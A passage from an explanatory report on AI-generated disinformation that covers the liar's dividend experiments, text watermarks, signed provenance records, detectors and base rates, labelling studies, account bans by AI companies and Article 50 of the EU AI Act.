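The numbers are changes in support, in standard deviations, compared with no response. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either false claim. The claims raised support most among members of the politician's own party, but also raised it among supporters of the other party.

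The remaining experiment compared three responses to a scandal described in writing: apologizing, simply denying it, and claiming that nobody can know what is true. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim that nobody can know than after the apology. Support after the simple denial was not clearly higher than after the apology, but the difference between the denial and the claim that nobody can know was small enough to be due to chance.

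That last comparison matters because politicians were denying scandals long before they could blame AI. Schiff and colleagues accept that the liar's dividend today may be no larger than what liars have always gained from a denial. Alternatively, plain denials may also work better now because the public already expects fakes. These experiments did not test this, but one could do so by reminding only some participants about AI fakes before they read the denial.

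It is also unclear whether people believed the lie. In the last experiment, 44% of those who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a false claim. The earlier experiments asked about belief in vaguer terms and found no clear change. Some people may have supported the politician because they admired the defiance or wanted an excuse to stay loyal.

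The politician's false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with no response. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. Only 23% to 33% of people who saw no response trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall. According to a summary of the study, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain.

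### Why video was harder to deny

Claims of fakery may have been less effective against video because people thought video was harder to fake, which corresponds to a low b in the formula for real-looking items. The wording may also have contributed. The politicians said that the written stories were untrue but that the videos were deepfakes, and it is harder to believe that someone made a deepfake than that a reporter got something wrong.

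The advantage of video may have shrunk by late 2026, since the last experiment took place in November 2022, before convincing AI video was cheap and easy to make. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and a false claim worked against video only in the second. That fits the idea that awareness of deepfakes helps liars, but the second experiment also came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when a claim that blamed political opponents may have been especially effective.

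Even if it does hold, it is bad for politicians who truthfully call something fake. If James Talarico, the target of the fake video in the Texas Senate race, called it a fake, he was saying what a guilty politician would say about a genuine video. Viewers who have learned to dismiss such claims will dismiss his too. Schiff and colleagues note that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend" either.

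### Claims of fakery outside the laboratory

Schiff and colleagues knew that the scandals in their study were real, but voters often have to judge a mixture of genuine and fake material. The Greek article *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI") (Βλαχάκης, 2026) describes how people have dismissed genuine videos as AI-generated, in cases involving Tesla and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

A French case from October 2026 is less clear-cut. Four days after riots broke out on 17 October, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of spreading AI-generated images and false stories about the unrest. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, points out that he did not say which images he meant. The violence was real, and fabricated images could circulate alongside genuine footage of it.

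Macron may have been right, and the newsletter does not show that he called any genuine image fake. But a claim this vague can make people doubt genuine footage without containing anything false about it. It is also almost impossible to disprove, so a politician who used the same wording dishonestly would be unlikely to be caught. If Macron had named particular images, reporters could have checked where each one came from.

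## Labels, watermarks, detectors and account bans

It is easier to check where a text or picture came from if the program that made it left a mark. European law has required many AI companies to add such marks since August 2026. Other defences include trying to detect machine text that carries no mark, telling readers that a machine wrote a text, and banning the accounts of the people who generated it. Most of these measures deal with who or what produced a text, not whether it is true.

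### Watermarks in the choice of words

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that software can detect but readers can't see. In a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023, software divides the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest before the model chooses each new word. The division depends on a secret key and the preceding text, so "large" may be favoured in one sentence and not in the next. The software then makes the favoured words slightly more likely, so a model that could equally well call a reservoir "large" or "big" tends to choose whichever is favoured.

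To check a text, someone with the key repeats the divisions and counts the favoured words. If G of the text's T words are favoured, and γ is the share expected by chance, then

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of favoured words exceeds what chance would produce. If half the vocabulary is favoured (γ = 0.5), a person who writes 200 words should use about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of about seven. A text with 130 has a z of 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high by chance. The checker can therefore choose a false alarm rate in advance by setting a threshold for z.

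Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. If 65% of the words are favoured whatever the length, 800 words give a z of 8.5, but 50 words give only 2.1, which about one human text in 60 would reach by chance. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI Act, exempts very short text and requires a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens. Many of the comments and posts in influence operations are shorter than 200 tokens. Pooling 20 posts of 50 words each from one account would raise z to about 9.5, but only if the same watermarked model had written all of them and nobody had changed the wording.

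Predictable text also carries a weaker watermark. After "The capital of Australia is", the model has only one good next word, so a small change to the word probabilities doesn't affect its choice.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text instead draws several candidate words at their normal probabilities, then uses a secret scoring rule to pick one in a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues described a trial of it in *Nature* in 2024. Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and others ordinary ones, and compared how often they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over nearly 20 million answers, the thumbs-up rates differed by about 0.01 percentage points and the thumbs-down rates by about 0.02, which chance could explain. Few users rate answers, so the trial could have missed a subtle loss of quality, but a serious one would probably have shown up. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act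 Newsletter #109*, reports that experts have since rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

Google uses the SynthID watermark in most of the text its models generate, according to Information Age. Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude in August 2026, and Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the change applies worldwide, not only in Europe. At the time, OpenAI's marking efforts focused on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

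### What a text watermark misses

Rewriting weakens the watermark. If someone replaces half of the 200 words in the example and the new words are favoured only as often as chance predicts, the count of favoured words falls from 130 to about 115 and z falls to 2.1. In practice z would probably fall further, because the preceding words determine which words are favoured at each point. Anthropic warns that detection may fail if a user heavily rewrites the text or mixes it with other writing, and that one of its models, Sonnet 4.6, may not carry the watermark reliably under some settings. InfoQ (2026) reports that open-source developers began producing countermeasures almost as soon as the watermark appeared.

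Open-weight models are a bigger problem for these watermarks. The software that picks a model's words also adds the watermark, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can turn the watermark off. CopyCop, the Russian network that probably ran its own models, would have had no reason to leave one on.

A mark can also appear on text that a person wrote. Axios reports that Claude may leave one after proofreading, formatting or translating someone's work. Suppose a whistleblower at the water company writes an accurate account of a failed test in poor English and has a chatbot correct it. The mayor could then cite a positive result from a watermark detector as proof that "AI wrote it". The detector would have correctly found a mark, but anyone who concluded that the test never failed would be wrong.

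Bontcheva and colleagues would let companies restrict text-watermark checks for now to verified experts, including fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and regulators, because the results can mislead. A resident who suspects the parasite story may therefore have to ask the local newspaper to check it. According to InfoQ, the watermark contains no information about the customer or the prompt, so a positive result would not identify the operator.

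### Signed records

Pictures, recordings and some documents can carry a signed record of their origin as well as a watermark. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A program that generates an image attaches a record of what made it and when, then signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the image or the record has changed. The code calls for companies to include signed, tamper-evident records in every file format that can hold them. The IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news, says C2PA is the only technology that meets this description.

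These records are easy to lose. A screenshot of a picture doesn't include its record, and neither does a paragraph copied from a signed document. InfoQ reports that OpenAI and Meta therefore put both C2PA records and watermarks in images. Plain text has nowhere to store a record, so a watermark alone is enough under the code.

Signatures may be more useful for proving that something is genuine, because an honest publisher wants to keep them attached. If a news agency signs its photographs, a newspaper can show that a picture of a riot is the one the agency supplied. Most mail servers already sign outgoing messages, and reporters have used those signatures to authenticate leaked emails. If such a signature survived on the reservoir mayor's email, the mayor would take a much greater risk by claiming that AI wrote it.

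A valid signature proves only who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, so a propagandist can validly sign a false article. Most genuine pictures have never had a signature, so treating every unsigned picture as suspect would be a mistake.

### Detectors and the base rate

A detector looks for signs of machine writing in the text itself and needs no cooperation from the company that made the model. Its usefulness depends heavily on how common machine text is. If 2% of 10,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text will flag 180 of the 200 machine-written posts and 98 of the 9,800 human ones. Only 180 of the 278 flagged posts, or 65%, are machine-written.

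In general, if s is the share of machine text, d the share of it the detector catches and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = sd / [sd + (1 − s)f]

The table keeps d at 90%.

| Share of texts that are machine-written | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 65% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

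Developers often test detectors on collections that are half machine-written. A platform where machine-written posts are rarer might rely on such a test and then find that people wrote a third, or even most, of the posts it deleted.

The best commercial detectors now have very low false alarm rates. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a 2025 working paper by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, compared Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and an older open-source detector on texts of many genres and lengths. The commercial products did better than the open-source one. Pangram missed almost no machine text and flagged almost no human text, even in passages of under 50 words and in text that other software had reworked to seem human. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy. If 2% of texts were machine-written, a detector with that false alarm rate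 that caught 98% of them would be correct in 80% of its flags.

That result is hard to reconcile with the European code, whose drafters judged in June 2026 that such detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements. But the AI Act requires a method that works on everything a company's system produces and withstands attempts to defeat it, while Jabarian and Imas tested particular models and disguises at one time. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) describes other research in which detectors range from near-perfect to consistently wrong. Detectors for one kind of text tend to do better than general ones, and short texts cause more errors. Some researchers also suspect that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language.

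Suvanto and colleagues avoided some of these problems by building a detector for a single genre. They took 1,400 statements or motions from each of the British and Swedish parliaments, all written before modern language models were in general use, and had models write new versions from summaries. They then trained a simple program to tell the two sets apart, using a method that lets a person inspect how it decides. They kept back genuine texts from 2021 and most of 2022 to measure false alarms on parliamentary writing. When they applied the program to later texts, they found a steady rise in undisclosed AI use in both parliaments.

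The same idea can be applied roughly to the fact-checked social media posts that Macko and colleagues examined. Their detectors flagged 0.93% of posts in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. If all of those were false alarms and the detectors caught half of all machine text, the 1.85% they flagged in 2023 implies that about 1.9% of that year's posts were machine-written. This estimate assumes that the mix of posts had not changed, but at least its false alarm rate comes from real posts.

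### What people infer from a label

*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, is an early test of labelling news headlines as AI-generated, with 4,976 participants in the US and the UK. Participants rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Altay and Gilardi found that people took the "AI-generated" label to mean that an AI had written everything without supervision.

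A label that lowers belief helps only when the labelled item is false. In the reservoir town, the water company might use a chatbot to translate an accurate boil-water notice into Polish, while a neighbour makes up the parasite story without AI. Only the notice would carry a label, so a resident who read the label as a warning would wrongly doubt the notice and trust the story.

Labels seem to have less effect on arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no clear effect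 on how much the message persuaded people, how accurate they found it or whether they would share it.

The two findings are compatible. Readers can't check the fact in a headline, so the source matters a great deal, but they can weigh the reasons in an argument for themselves. Chatbots also reduced belief in conspiracy theories among people who knew they were talking to a machine. A label is therefore unlikely to protect anyone from a well-chosen set of true but misleading facts.

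The wording of a label also matters. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a 2025 paper by Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, compared labels that describe how an item was made with labels that warn it could mislead. In two experiments with 7,579 people, every label lowered belief in the claims, but labels that mentioned only AI did little to change whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with the posts. A label that says a post is misleading is a more direct way to stop people spreading a falsehood, but somebody has to check the claim first.

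### Short and long disclosures in news

Newspapers use AI for honest work too, and may worry that they will lose readers if they disclose it. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a laboratory with 40 people. Each read 12 short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. The first four had no disclosure. For the other eight, some participants saw one line about AI use, while others saw a paragraph that also described the AI's tasks, said that a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

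Six of the 40 participants said they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, even though it appeared at the top and the researchers had told them to read it. The researchers excluded them from the analysis. Readers scrolling through a feed would presumably miss disclosures more often.

Among the remaining 34 participants, a one-line disclosure made no clear difference to trust. A paragraph-long disclosure lowered trust in lifestyle articles to 9.2 out of 15, from 9.9 without a disclosure, but left trust in political articles unchanged. After the session without disclosures, half of the participants said they would subscribe to the fictional outlet. After reading largely AI-written articles with the long disclosure, 22% (four of 18) said they would.

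These numbers are too small to guide a newspaper's policy. Everyone saw the articles without disclosures first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could explain part of the change. One of the significance values that the paper describes as adjusted for multiple comparisons looks unadjusted. The paragraph differed from the single line in both length and content, so it is unclear which of these put people off.

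In the interviews, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the long disclosure, although it had lowered trust, and several others wanted a short notice with details a click away. People may want to know how a newspaper uses AI and still think less of it once they do. This need not be irrational, because the disclosure has worked if it lowers trust in articles that deserve less.

Disclosures prompted people to look at an article's source more often. They did so for 31% of articles without a disclosure, 42% with a one-line disclosure and 46% with a one-paragraph disclosure. This could be a benefit even when trust does not change. However, participants said they looked mostly because a topic interested them, so disclosures may not lead people to check the claims that most need checking.

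### Whether unlabelled items gain credibility

A reader who sees labels on some items may take an unlabelled one to be human-written, or even true. But a missing label is no reason to trust a post more if the people who post deceptive text don't use labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are machine-written, ten of these are deceptive and unlabelled, and honest authors label 30 of the other 90. Machine-written posts make up 10% of all posts but only about 7% of unlabelled ones. All ten deceptive posts are among the 970 without labels, so they make up 1.03% of unlabelled posts, slightly more than their 1% share of all posts.

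People may still find unlabelled text more credible when other text is labelled as AI-generated. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines but not others. When no headline carried a warning, participants would have shared 29.8% of the false ones. Warnings cut that to 16.1% for the false headlines that had them, but raised it to 36.2% for those that didn't. AI labels may have a smaller effect, because they say less about truth than these warnings did, and so their absence should mean less to readers. But the calculation shows that any such gain in credibility would be a mistake.

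AI-generated content often carries no label. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 US campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose it. Some of these videos used AI only for harmless background footage, but a viewer who took a missing label as a sign of authenticity would have been wrong about most of the 220.

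### How monitoring leads to a ban

A company that runs a chatbot can act against the user instead of the text. It sees requests, answers and account details such as payment methods and login times. Automated filters flag suspicious activity, and investigators look for other accounts with the same prompts, schedules or targets. If the evidence points to an influence operation, the company closes the whole group of accounts and may warn social media platforms or other AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic published the cases of the Russian, Iranian and French operations after investigations of this kind.

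Companies need people for this work because so few accounts belong to influence operations. Suppose 100 of ten million accounts do, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag 90 of the accounts run by operations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so automatic bans would punish more than a hundred honest users for every account run by an operation. Looking for links between accounts reduces these mistakes, since an honest user's account is unlikely to share a schedule, a prompt and a payment card with 50 others.

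Looking for patterns across many requests reduces users' privacy, because the system processes everyone's conversations, including those of journalists and activists.

A banned operator can open another account, so a ban works mainly by raising the operator's costs. Musser thought propagandists would go back to human writers if each output had a 4% chance of being detected. At that rate, an account would last for 25 outputs on average. An operator who has to replace accounts that often may give up, switch to another company, or move to a private model.

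Account bans by AI companies don't stop people who run models on their own computers. Social media platforms can still act against these people, who need accounts to post and reach an audience.

### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

Leading AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do if a model acquires them. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The April 2025 version removed persuasion, which OpenAI said it would address through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

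Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model that reaches such a threshold is supposed to get stronger safeguards before wide release.

OpenAI's approach suits the operations that companies have exposed, most of which failed for lack of an audience, something a laboratory persuasion test can't predict. Investigators can examine what an operator does. But investigations start only after misuse has begun, and they don't cover what the company itself might do with an unusually persuasive model. By 2026, chatbots were more persuasive in text conversations than professional fundraisers and champion debaters, which strengthens the case for testing models before release.

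Neither approach is very relevant to ordinary false articles. The French agency needed a model that could rewrite news in 20 languages, and no company could withhold that ability without making its product much less useful.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

European law now requires some marks and labels. Article 50 of the AI Act distinguishes providers, who supply AI systems, from deployers, who use them for work, and people who post as a hobby are neither.

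| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployers who make deepfakes | Tell people that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
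| Deployers who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Tell people that AI generated or altered the text, unless the exception for human review applies | 2 August 2026 |

The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as far as technically feasible. An amendment published on 24 July gave existing systems four more months to comply but did not delay the duties of deployers (European Union, 2026). Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* on 2 December that the extra time had run out, so it is too early to know how well companies have complied. A California transparency law took effect in the same week as the European rules, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

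The exception for text is wide, because a publisher needs no label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission (2026) says in its guidelines that the review must include fact-checking, and that a spell-check or a review by a second AI system doesn't count. Readers should also be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. A newspaper that published an AI summary of a town council decision on its website without such a review would need to label it. A news summary that a chatbot gives to one user would not need a label, because nobody has published it.

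The code of practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signing is voluntary and doesn't prove that a company obeys the law, but regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are good enough.

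For open-weight models, the code requires little that would stop an operator. Their developers need only remind users in the documentation not to remove the records attached to files. The code encourages, but does not require, developers to build watermarks into the models.

The law could still be useful against operations with a known owner in Europe. The French agency published its articles in 2025, before the duty to label them existed. If a similar agency did the same today, regulators would not have to prove that any article was false. They could ask whether AI had written it and whether a responsible person had checked it, and a watermark might help with the first question. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the lower figure applies, so an agency with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. If an anonymous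 website in another country published the parasite story, regulators would have to find out who ran it before they could fine anyone.
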